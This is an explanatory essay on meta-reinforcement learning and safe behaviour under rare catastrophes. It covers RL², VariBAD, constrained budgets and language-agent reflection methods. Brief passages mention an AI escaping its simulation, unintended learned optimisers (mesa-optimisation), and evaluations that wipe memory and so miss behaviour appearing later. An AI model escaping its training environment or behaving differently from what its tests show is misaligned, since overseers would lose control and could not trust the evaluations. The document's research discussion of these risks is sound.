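# Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Safe Behaviour When Catastrophes Are Rare

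## What is a meta-reinforcement learning agent, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Such an agent usually masters one problem and has to start again on the next. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) instead trains an agent on many related problems so that it becomes good at learning new ones, often within a few attempts. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot chef that practises in many kitchens before a customer buys it and puts it in an unfamiliar one, where the pots and spices are in different places. Training the robot from scratch in the customer's kitchen would take too long and could be dangerous, because an untrained robot begins by acting at random.

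This kind of practice makes the robot adapt faster, but doesn't necessarily make it careful. It still has to explore the new kitchen, and it can break things while exploring.

### One task

A simpler example is a robot that starts in the middle of a dark room of nine by nine squares and senses only which square it is standing on. The room contains a goal and some pits. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar test world called SafeDarkRoom, one version of which has 25 hidden obstacles on its 81 squares. Grids with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles are still a standard test, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) also uses one.

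The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, here its square. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring square. After each action the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is just a number: say 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule the robot follows, giving the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting square until time runs out. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards:

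$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is the full record of the episode, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so reaching the goal sooner is worth more. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices.

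### Many tasks and two loops

In meta-RL, the positions of the goal and the pits change, so the robot can't rely on memorising one route. Each layout is a separate *task*, with its own rewards and dangers, and the *task distribution* gives the probability of drawing each one. The agent spends a series of episodes on one task before moving to another. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) called this series a *trial* in *RL²*. In the first episode of a trial, the robot explores. By the third or fourth, it should go directly to the goal while avoiding any dangerous squares it found earlier.

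Two kinds of learning are going on here, at different speeds. The *outer loop* is slow: over a great many tasks it adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network. The *inner loop* is fast: it is whatever the agent does within one trial to get better at the task in hand. The outer loop judges the inner loop by results. In the notation of Beck and colleagues, lightly adapted, it looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

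$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=K+1}^{H} G(\tau_k)\right]\right]$$

where $M$ is a task drawn from the distribution $p(M)$, $H$ is the number of episodes in a trial, and $K$ is the number of episodes at the start that do not count.

The choice of $K$ matters a good deal for safety. With $K = 0$, the agent has to do well from its first step. With a larger $K$, it gets a period of free exploration in which nothing that goes wrong lowers its score, so a robot trained this way may well learn to locate pits by walking into them. Beck and colleagues observe that the two settings produce different exploration strategies, and that free exploration leaves room for more risk.

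The inner loop can take two different forms. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), the agent adapts by changing its weights. The outer loop finds good starting weights $\phi_0$. On a new task, the agent collects some episodes and then takes a gradient step, $\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla J(\phi_0)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. This changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised its return. In RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts through memory. Its network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from each step to the next. This memory lasts across the episodes of a trial, and the agent resets it at the start of each new trial. In the dark room, a MAML agent that hits an obstacle cannot change its weights until it has finished collecting episodes, whereas a recurrent agent can react on its next move. But gradient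 steps can in principle keep improving the agent on a task quite unlike the training ones, while Beck and colleagues warn that a recurrent agent trained on a narrow set of tasks may generalise poorly beyond them.

Adaptation with fixed weights is now usually called *in-context reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the term to agents that solve new tasks by taking in their history of observations and actions, without changing their parameters. Many of these agents use a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, whereas RL² used a recurrent network. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) places language agents in the same line of work when they keep written reflections or reusable workflows from earlier attempts and consult them later.

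### Catastrophes

The robot in SafeDarkRoom learns where the obstacles are by stepping on them. Each time, it incurs a cost of 1 and can keep moving. If the obstacles were pits deep enough to destroy the robot, it could not learn to avoid them by falling into one.

The usual definition of such harms comes from *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an event a catastrophe if it is so bad that even one occurrence is too many, such as a self-driving car speeding up on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. During training, a judge, which Christiano calls an oracle, can look at any record of observations and actions, real or invented, and rule on whether it is catastrophic. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to ask the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure. In the version of the problem closest to meta-RL, the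 agent first gets a large number of training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty. It is then evaluated on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe in deployment and how much reward it earns there.

Jessica Taylor's version, in the post *Online Learning 2*, makes the same division for a simpler problem, a choice among fixed options (a "bandit" problem). In the exploration phase, the learner may pick catastrophic options because the consequences are simulated or because human overseers merely evaluate the choice. In the deployment phase, it has to pick an option that almost always avoids catastrophe. *Online Learning 2* adds that failures in the exploration phase are no longer harmless if an AI system can escape its simulation.

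Some researchers set a stricter standard. Owain Evans, in *Safe RL + Human Intervention*, requires zero catastrophes in training as well as in deployment, partly because humans are hard to simulate well enough. Most work on meta-RL is more permissive and forbids catastrophes only in deployment. For example, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, let the agent violate constraints freely in a simulator but forbid violations on the real task.

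A meta-RL agent is still learning while it is in use. It enters a new room without knowing where anything is, yet it must avoid catastrophes from the first step of the first episode.

Christiano assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A reader's comment under the post objects that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, some environments will end in disaster whatever the agent does. One could avoid this problem by limiting what the environment can do or by judging the agent's decisions. Christiano's own criteria are closer to the second approach, since a record should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were ones it should have been able to handle.

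If the pits in the dark room give no warning, the robot can be certain of avoiding them only by standing still, which earns nothing. But suppose a draught blows from each pit into the squares around it. The robot can then back away when it feels a draught and explore where the air is still. If it ignores a draught and falls, it has plainly made a bad decision. SafeDarkRoom has no such draughts, so an agent that explores cannot be sure of avoiding its first collision. The environment therefore tests whether an agent can limit the number of its collisions.

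### Budgets for harm

Most research on safe RL uses a different standard, the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Altman's work of 1999. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the package of states, actions, rewards and rules introduced above. The constrained version adds a second signal, the *cost* $c_t$, which counts harm at each step, and a *budget* $\delta$ for the total. With $G_c(\tau) = \sum_t c_t$ for the cost of an episode, the problem is

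$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[G(\tau)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[G_c(\tau)\right] \le \delta$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. For agents that adapt in context, Moeini and colleagues apply the limit to every episode of the trial separately, so that an agent cannot make up for a reckless first episode with a careful tenth one:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H} G(\tau_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k$$

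This deliberately permits some harm. In SafeDarkRoom the test budgets run from 1 to 10 per episode, so an agent given the largest budget may hit ten obstacles per episode on average and still comply. The limit also applies to the *expected* cost, so it does little to constrain the worst episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a simple example. With a budget of 25, a policy has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

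They found the same pattern in trained agents. On a simulated navigation task, policies from constrained policy optimisation, a standard safe-RL algorithm, had a mean cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. These policies also barely performed the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for other algorithms. They were ordinary RL agents rather than meta-RL ones, but the constraint is the same.

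Wachi and colleagues set out several stricter constraints, including a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a requirement that the total cost stay within its limit with probability 1. The first is closest to how Christiano scores an agent. In practice, "safe" often refers to the weaker kind of constraint. For example, Ni and Kamgarpour aim for no violations in the real world, but they count a policy as satisfying its constraint when it does so in expectation.

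One could also keep the CMDP and set the budget to zero. If costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that harm has probability zero, so the two standards are equivalent. I therefore think the main difficulty is estimating the expected cost, rather than the formula itself. The estimate has to come from training episodes, and if none of them contained the catastrophe, it is zero for a reckless policy as well as a careful one.

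### Three ways for a danger to be unseen

People call a danger "unseen in training" in at least three different situations, and a method that handles one may not help in another.

A danger can be *unsampled*: possible under the training distribution, but absent from the tasks that training happened to draw. If one room in 10,000 has a pit directly beside the starting square, and training uses 10,000 rooms, the chance that none of them has such a pit is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37 percent. Drawing more rooms would fix this, but the number of samples needed can be very large. *Online Learning 2* scores an option by its reward minus $C/\tau$, where $C$ is the catastrophic risk and $\tau$ is the tolerance for risk, here a tiny number. A standard bandit algorithm then needs a number of tries that grows roughly as $1/\tau^2$ when $\tau$ is small. Even the crudest check, trying one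 option repeatedly, takes on the order of $1/\tau$ tries. Taylor proposes drawing examples from a guess about where each option is likely to go wrong. If that guess never understates the weight of a risky input by more than a known factor, the number of tries depends on that factor and no longer on $1/\tau$. Taylor concedes that such a guess may be very hard to find.

A danger is *shifted* if it is familiar in kind but appears in a new place or at a new strength. Moeini and colleagues trained their agents in rooms where obstacles and goals cluster near the centre and tested them in rooms where both cluster near the edges. In training, the chance of an obstacle on a square falls off as $e^{-\alpha d}$ with its distance $d$ from the centre; in testing, it grows as $e^{\alpha d}$. They also tested simulated walking robots on speed limits held out of training. They consider this problem easier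 because the new limits come from the same range as the old ones, so the agent can interpolate. The line between shifted and unsampled dangers is not sharp. For any finite $\alpha$, a room with its obstacles at the edges could have appeared in training, though this was very unlikely. As $\alpha$ grows, the overlap between the two distributions approaches zero.

Finally, a danger can be *of a new kind*. Suppose one floor tile in the dark room carries an electric current. None of the training rooms had live tiles, so drawing more rooms from the same distribution would not help. The engineers who wrote the cost function may never have thought of live tiles either, in which case the function would not count the harm and even a budget of zero would not rule it out. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a cost signal and does not remove the risk from hazards that nobody modelled.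 The live tile gives the robot no clue that it has learned to recognise, but some new dangers do. An open lift shaft, for example, lets in a draught much as a pit does, so a robot that has learned to back away from draughts might avoid the shaft without ever having met one.

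## How does a recurrent agent learn to adapt across episodes?

When the robot in the dark room bumps into an obstacle, it should avoid that square for the rest of the trial. A recurrent agent has to remember this in its internal state, a list of numbers that the network recomputes at every step from the previous list and the latest input. In November 2016, Duan and colleagues described a way to train such a network. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had developed nearly the same method in parallel and described it the same month in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

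### The inputs and the training loop

At each step, the RL² network receives the current state $s_t$, the agent's previous action $a_{t-1}$, the reward $r_{t-1}$ that followed it, and a flag $d_{t-1}$, which is 1 if that action ended the episode and 0 otherwise. On the first step of a trial, placeholders replace the last three inputs.

An ordinary agent can manage with the state alone, because the training algorithm deals with the rewards. Here the network itself has to work out from the rewards which task it is in. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the network, its performance on bandit problems fell to chance. The previous action matters because the agent picks actions at random, using the probabilities that the network puts out, so the network would otherwise have no record of which one it took. The flag marks a restart. Without it, the robot would seem to have jumped back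 to the middle of the room. (The bandit agents of Wang and colleagues received a step counter instead of a flag.)

Writing $h_t$ for the memory, the network computes

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

and the outer loop looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise the discounted reward of the whole trial:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{HT} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]\right]$$

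Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $t$ counts steps through all $H$ episodes of $T$ steps without starting again at each one. None of the episodes is free, so this is the setting $K = 0$ from the previous section. The training loop is short:

```
start with random weights θ
repeat:
    for each trial in a batch:
        draw a task M from p(M)
        reset the memory h; set a, r, d to placeholders
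        for each of the H episodes:
            put the agent in a starting state s of M
            until the episode ends:
                h ← f(h, s, a, r, d)
                draw an action a from the policy, given h
                carry out a; observe the new s, r and d
    adjust θ to raise the total reward per trial
```

Any standard RL algorithm can carry out the last line of the loop. It makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it, including rewards in later episodes. If searching a corner for ten steps in the first episode leads to three quick runs to the goal afterwards, training reinforces the search, even though the loop contains no explicit instruction to explore.

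### What the trained agents could do

Both groups began with bandit problems, in which each option, or "arm", has its own unknown chance of giving a reward of 1. Duan and colleagues drew these chances uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared the trained network with hand-designed algorithms. The strongest of these overall was the Gittins index, which gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it. Choosing the arm with the highest score is Bayes-optimal when play goes on forever and later rewards count for less, but Duan and colleagues had to approximate the index. The table gives average total rewards over 1,000 new problems.

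| Pulls | Arms | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² performed about as well as the Gittins index except on long bandit problems with many arms, where it did worse. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins algorithm, and it performed as well as the algorithm. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find it.

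RL² showed a similar pattern on randomly generated problems with ten states and five actions. With 10 episodes per trial, it earned 156.2 against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method, but with 100 episodes it earned less, 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. The researchers attribute its advantage at 10 episodes to the trained network having learned to stop exploring sooner, since ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in such a problem.

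In the largest test, the agent searched for a target in a maze that it saw through a simulated camera. The maze and its target stayed the same for two episodes and then changed. In new mazes, successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In mazes larger than any used in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights. Even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. The reward was 1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for each step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. The penalty for a collision was therefore a fortieth of the penalty for a step, which gave the agent almost no incentive to avoid walls except to save time.

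Wang and colleagues report a similar experiment in which an agent took about 100 steps to find a hidden goal and about 30 to reach it on later visits. A network without memory did not improve.

In another bandit problem, the agent has to give up reward to get information. Nine of the eleven arms give a reward of 1 and one gives 5. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm gives 5. The agent has five pulls. If it starts with the informative arm, it can get an average of 0.55 from that pull and 5 from each of the other four, for an average total of 20.55. If it instead tries the other ten arms one by one until it finds the best one, it averages 11. The trained agent pulled the informative arm first and then went straight to the best one. Standard bandit algorithms did worse because they do not exploit the link between the arms.

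### Why the memory comes to hold a belief

A small bandit problem shows what the memory has to contain. It has two equally common tasks. In the "A-rich" task, arm A gives a reward with probability 0.75 and arm B with probability 0.25. In the "B-rich" task, these probabilities are swapped. Suppose the agent happens to pull A first in 3,200 training trials, 1,600 of each type.

A fails to pay in 400 of the A-rich trials and in 1,200 of the B-rich ones. The network has received identical inputs in all 1,600 of these, so it has to respond to them all in the same way. Since 75 percent of them are B-rich, the response that earns most on average is the best response to a 75 percent chance of being in the B-rich task. Bayes' rule gives the same number. Writing $b_t(M)$ for the belief in task $M$ before the pull at step $t$,

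$$b_{t+1}(M) = \frac{b_t(M)\,P(r_t \mid M, a_t)}{\sum_{M'} b_t(M')\,P(r_t \mid M', a_t)}$$

$$b_2(\text{A-rich}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.75} = 0.25$$

The expected payment is now $0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.375$ from A and 0.625 from B, so the agent should switch to B. B pays on the next pull in 100 of the remaining A-rich trials and 900 of the B-rich ones, so if the agent sees B pay, its belief that the trial is A-rich falls to 0.1. If B then fails on the third pull, 75 A-rich and 225 B-rich trials are left, and the belief returns to 0.25. The agent should stay with B because one failure doesn't outweigh the earlier evidence.

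Each pull multiplies the odds between the two tasks by 3 or by 1/3, so the agent only needs to remember a running count of how many results have favoured each task. It would lose reward if it stored less than this, and would gain nothing from storing more, such as the order of the results.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, made this argument in general form. They began with a network that predicts the next observation $x_t$ from the earlier ones $x_{<t}$. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. Training draws a task, generates observations from it and never tells the network which task it was. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is then

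$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t})$$

This is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by how probable each task is given the evidence so far. The network never has to calculate Bayes' rule explicitly, because the training examples already occur in the proportions the rule would give. For an agent that acts, the aim is high return rather than accurate prediction, and the outer loop searches for the Bayes-optimal strategy. The memory has to keep a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that retains everything relevant to the decision. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict tosses of a biased coin, its memory states formed a grid very like the one that counts of heads and tails would make.

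The argument holds only if the network is large enough and training finds the best strategy, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The weaker results of RL² with 50 arms show how it can fail. The agent's prior also depends on its training tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities always summed to 1, the agents learned to treat a failure of one arm as evidence in favour of the other. They did well on such pairs but worse than other agents when the arms were independent.

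A belief can also make an agent look as if it is planning. Wang and colleagues tested this with the "two-step task" from neuroscience, in which the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to place X with probability 0.75 and to place Y otherwise; the other has the opposite probabilities. One place gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which place is better changes from trial to trial. Suppose the agent takes the action that usually leads to Y, lands in X by chance and gets a reward. Its belief that X is the better place rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the other action now has a 0.66 chance of reward and the same action only 0.34. The trained agent switched, whereas an agent that repeats whatever was rewarded would not have. Neuroscientists usually read such switching as a sign of planning with a model of the world, though Wang and colleagues suspected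 that their network switched without planning.

### Is there really a belief inside?

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on 20-step sequences from ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, all simple enough that the exact Bayes-optimal strategy could be computed. The networks' predictions, and their rewards in the bandit tasks, were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal strategy. Training runs with different random starting weights converged on the same behaviour.

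They then compared the agents' memories by training a small network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, and testing whether the receiving agent would produce the same output from the translated memory. Translation from the recurrent network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well in nearly every case, but the reverse was less reliable, probably because the recurrent network stores more than it needs. For example, the Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, since both contain two heads and one tail, but the recurrent network may be in a different state after each.

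This is good evidence about how the networks behave but weaker evidence about how they compute. Even an untrained network's memory could often be translated fairly accurately, probably because a large random network gives every history its own pattern of activity. Reading a belief out of a network's memory therefore doesn't show that the network uses it, so the match in outputs matters more. All fourteen tasks were also tiny, and Mikulik and colleagues warn that training may not reach the Bayes-optimal strategy in harder ones.

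In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) compared an ordinary recurrent agent with a second agent they trained. They wiped the second agent's memory after every episode, but told it which task it was in from the second episode on. If the ordinary agent's memory mainly carries a belief about the task, the two should behave alike, and they did. In a bandit problem where one arm always gives a reward and the other never does, both averaged 9.5 out of 10, the expected score for one random guess and nine correct choices. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. However, each environment had only two tasks, so the memory needed to carry just one bit between episodes, and almost any successful agent would have passed this test.

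Alver and Precup also use the belief account to explain failures that other researchers had reported. For instance, an RL² agent that had learned to walk a simulated ant robot forwards could not walk it backwards. Walking backwards was not among the training tasks, so the agent had never learned to form the belief that this was its task. Their explanation of why RL² does badly when rewards are rare is less convincing. They argue that the agent learns nothing about the task from a step without a reward. But in their own bandit problem, the agent can infer with certainty from a single unrewarded pull that the other arm is the good one. It seems more likely that rare rewards give the outer loop too little to learn from.

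### An explicit belief: VariBAD

In RL² the belief, if there is one, is mixed up with everything else in the memory. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, gave it a place of its own. Their agent has three parts:

- an *encoder*, a recurrent network that reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ and puts out a probability distribution $q(z \mid \tau_{:t})$ over a short list of numbers $z$ that describes the task;
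- a *decoder*, which uses $z$ to predict the states and rewards that the agent's actions lead to;
- a policy, which chooses actions from the current state and the distribution over $z$.

The policy receives the whole distribution, usually as a mean and a spread for each number, so it can act differently when the agent is unsure. Training maximises return together with a second quantity, which scores the belief at every step $t$:

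$$\text{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\left[\log p(\tau \mid z)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(z \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(z \mid \tau_{:t-1})\right)$$

The first term is high when the decoder predicts the whole trial $\tau$ well, including the part that hasn't happened yet. Training can score these predictions because the full trial has been recorded by then, and the encoder learns to infer what places the agent has not visited are like. The second term penalises the new belief for moving away from the previous one, so the belief changes only as far as better predictions justify. The decoder is not used after training. Without the decoder and this extra score, VariBAD would reduce to RL².

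Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. As the agent moved, its predicted chance of reward dropped to zero on each empty square it had visited, and it went on to search the others. From the second episode, a Bayes-optimal agent performs as well as one that knows where the goal is. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. *Posterior sampling*, a common shortcut in which the agent guesses one possible goal, walks there and guesses again, needed six episodes. With simulated walking robots, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and RL² was slower and less stable in training. Adapting that quickly helps with safety, but a Bayes-optimal agent takes care only when carelessness would lower its expected return.

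Engineers can also inspect an explicit belief. If a version of VariBAD for the dark room had learned to predict pits, they could check where it predicted them before letting it move. They should not rely on this in unfamiliar rooms, because Zintgraf and colleagues expect that outside the training distribution the encoder will update the belief incorrectly and the policy will be unable to interpret the result.

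### A surprise, or textbook theory?

Wang and colleagues wrote that the second learning procedure "emerges naturally from the setup rather than being specially engineered". A report that this had surprised people at DeepMind set off a long argument on an online forum for AI-safety researchers.

Some readers took it as evidence for *mesa-optimisation*, the idea that a trained system may develop its own unintended optimisation process. The conditions seemed worryingly common: a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a series of related tasks. They also pointed out that the people reporting the surprise were experts.

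Critics replied that this was elementary theory. If an agent cannot see which task it is in, the best policy has to depend on what it has observed so far, and such a policy will improve as observations accumulate. They thought the result sounded dramatic only because researchers call the standard solutions to bandit problems "learning algorithms". The leading critic accepted that the network learns through its activity rather than its weights, and that one can reasonably call this a separate learning algorithm, but objected to treating it as news. Another critic argued that a very simple rule, such as choosing whichever picture was rewarded last time, could pass some of the tests. Defenders answered that the networks do more than this, and cited the work on Bayesian statistics in the networks' memories.

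The critics have the stronger case on novelty. Duan and colleagues set out to produce a learning algorithm that was itself learned, described their set-up as a problem of partial observability, and traced the idea back to control theory from 1960. But an effect that theory predicts can still surprise engineers. Ortega and colleagues show that it can arise even when nobody has prepared a set of tasks. Suppose a system with a finite memory learns from one endless stream of data. Its memory must return to some state again and again, and each stretch of data between two such returns works like a separate training task. They warn that what the system learns in this way is hard to control, and regard possible harmful results as an open problem in AI safety. A test that wipes the memory after each episode can therefore miss behaviour that would appear later in a trial.

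Contributors to the forum disagreed about whether larger agents of this kind will learn to plan. One thought it likely, because a natural way to approximate the Bayes-optimal choice is to imagine several possible worlds and work out where each action would lead. Another expected learned planning to remain weak unless programmers build planning in. Neither had an experiment to settle the question, and showing that an agent matches Bayes-optimal behaviour on small bandit problems would not settle it.

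Wang and colleagues' result drew interest partly from neuroscience. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment by Hattori and colleagues on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Learning from one session to the next relied on changes in the connections between neurons there, while learning within a session relied on the region's ongoing activity. This resembles the division between weights and memory in RL².

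### From recurrent networks to language models

A recurrent network has to compress a whole trial into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can keep the individual steps in its context and attend to them, which helps when a trial is long. AMAGO, an agent design from 2023, keeps the basic method of RL² but trains a transformer on these long histories.

Laskin and colleagues' *algorithm distillation* replaces reinforcement learning in the outer loop with imitation. Engineers first train ordinary RL agents, each on its own task, and record their actions and results from the first episode to the last. A transformer then learns to predict each action from the history before it. Because the recorded agents improve over time, the transformer can predict their later actions well only if it has learned how they improve. On a new task, it generates its own actions, adds the results to its context and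 improves in the same way. The records also include any collisions the original agents had while learning, and plain imitation does not remove them. Kwon and colleagues' safe version of the method adds limits on harm.

Language models can apply the same idea in words. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, with a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, then reads this and the record of the attempt before trying again. Training also improves the reflections, because each one is credited with the reward from the next attempt.

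The objective resembles that of RL², except that it discounts attempts separately from steps. If $g_n$ is the discounted return of attempt $n$, counting from 0, LaMer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,n}\, g_n\right]$$

With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0$, only the first attempt counts. Higher values make it more worthwhile to use an early attempt to gather information. Jiang and colleagues normally used 0.6, although 0.9 worked better on the puzzle game MineSweeper.

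The experiments compared LaMer with ordinary RL on MineSweeper, Sokoban (a game about pushing boxes into place) and Webshop (a simulated online shop). Both methods used the same number of training attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts had to run one after another. The table shows the percentage of tasks that LaMer and the strongest ordinary RL method solved within one, two and three attempts.

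| Environment | Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary RL | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The model trained with ordinary RL gained little from further attempts because it tended to repeat itself. LaMer's model kept more variety in what it tried and made better use of its failures. It also did better on a kind of household chore it had not practised. After training on four other kinds in a text-based simulation, it completed 81 percent of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1 percent for ordinary RL.

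The reflections seem to work somewhat like the counts in the bandit example. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on MineSweeper, the model succeeded 80.5 percent of the time with only the reflections, 74.4 percent with both the reflections and the full record of earlier attempts, and 69.5 percent with only the record. A short summary of what mattered helped the model more than the complete history, even though the history contained more information.

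On the first attempt, however, LaMer did worse than ordinary RL in two of the three environments. In MineSweeper, it solved 44.1 percent of the boards on the first attempt, compared with 52 percent for ordinary RL. Accepting a worse first attempt in exchange for better results on later ones makes sense in a game where the player can click on a mine and start the same board again, but not where a mistake rules out a second attempt.

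## When does this training make an agent cautious?

The outer loop keeps whatever behaviour earns the most reward per trial, averaged over the training tasks. If training works well, the agent ends up close to the Bayes-optimal policy for those tasks. It then takes a precaution if the average loss this prevents is larger than the reward it gives up, and skips it otherwise.

### A ten-step example

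Suppose a trial lasts ten steps. At each step the agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a risky one, which gives a reward of 2. In 999 tasks out of 1,000 the risky action is harmless. In the remaining task, the first risky action ends the trial and leaves the agent with a total return of $-C$. The agent gets no information in advance about which task it is in.

An agent that always plays safe earns 10. One that always takes the risky action earns on average

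$$0.999 \times 20 - 0.001 \times C = 19.98 - 0.001\,C$$

With $C = 5{,}000$ this comes to 14.98, so a well-trained agent gambles. It gains nothing by playing safe for a few steps first, because safe actions give no information about the trap. Playing safe is better only when $C$ exceeds 9,980, nearly a thousand times the return of a careful trial. Below that figure, better training makes the agent gamble more reliably. It will hit every trap it meets, which fails Christiano's standard that even one catastrophe is too many.

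Now add a third action, an inspection that uses one step, pays nothing and reveals whether there is a trap. The agent then takes nine risky actions if the task is clear and nine safe ones if it isn't:

$$0.999 \times 18 + 0.001 \times 9 \approx 17.99$$

| Training tasks | Always risky | Always safe | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 has a trap, $C = 1{,}000$ | 18.98 | 10 | 17.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 has a trap, $C = 5{,}000$ | 14.98 | 10 | 17.99 |
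| 1 in 1,000 has a trap, $C = 20{,}000$ | −0.02 | 10 | 17.99 |
| No traps | 20 | 10 | 18 |

If a fraction $p$ of tasks have traps, inspecting beats the blind gamble when

$$p\,(C + 9) > 2\,(1 - p)$$

The left side is the gain from inspecting in tasks with a trap, where the agent earns 9 instead of losing $C$. The right side is the loss from inspecting in all other tasks, where the agent gives up one risky step worth 2. With one trap per 1,000 tasks, inspecting raises the average return once $C$ exceeds 1,989. At $C = 5{,}000$, it does so only if at least one task in about 2,500 has a trap. If the agent never meets a trap in training, even if traps exist, it earns 18 by inspecting and 20 by not inspecting. The outer loop then tends to remove any habit of inspecting that the agent started with.

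This kind of inspection is the most useful form of caution that meta-RL can teach, because the agent gives up very little reward and avoids the trap every time. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar example, a racing driver on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times at the start to test the grip. This slows the first episode, and the driver does it only because knowing the grip saves time later. If every training track had the same grip, the test would waste time.

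### Why the size of the worst case doesn't matter by itself

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, describe Bayes-optimal agents as neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. Risk-neutral means that only the average return counts. Offered a box of marbles that pays 0 for certain and another whose payoffs vary but average 0, such an agent is indifferent. A risk-averse agent picks the certain box. One simple way to model risk aversion is to add a multiple of the variance to the average, using a negative multiplier $\beta$:

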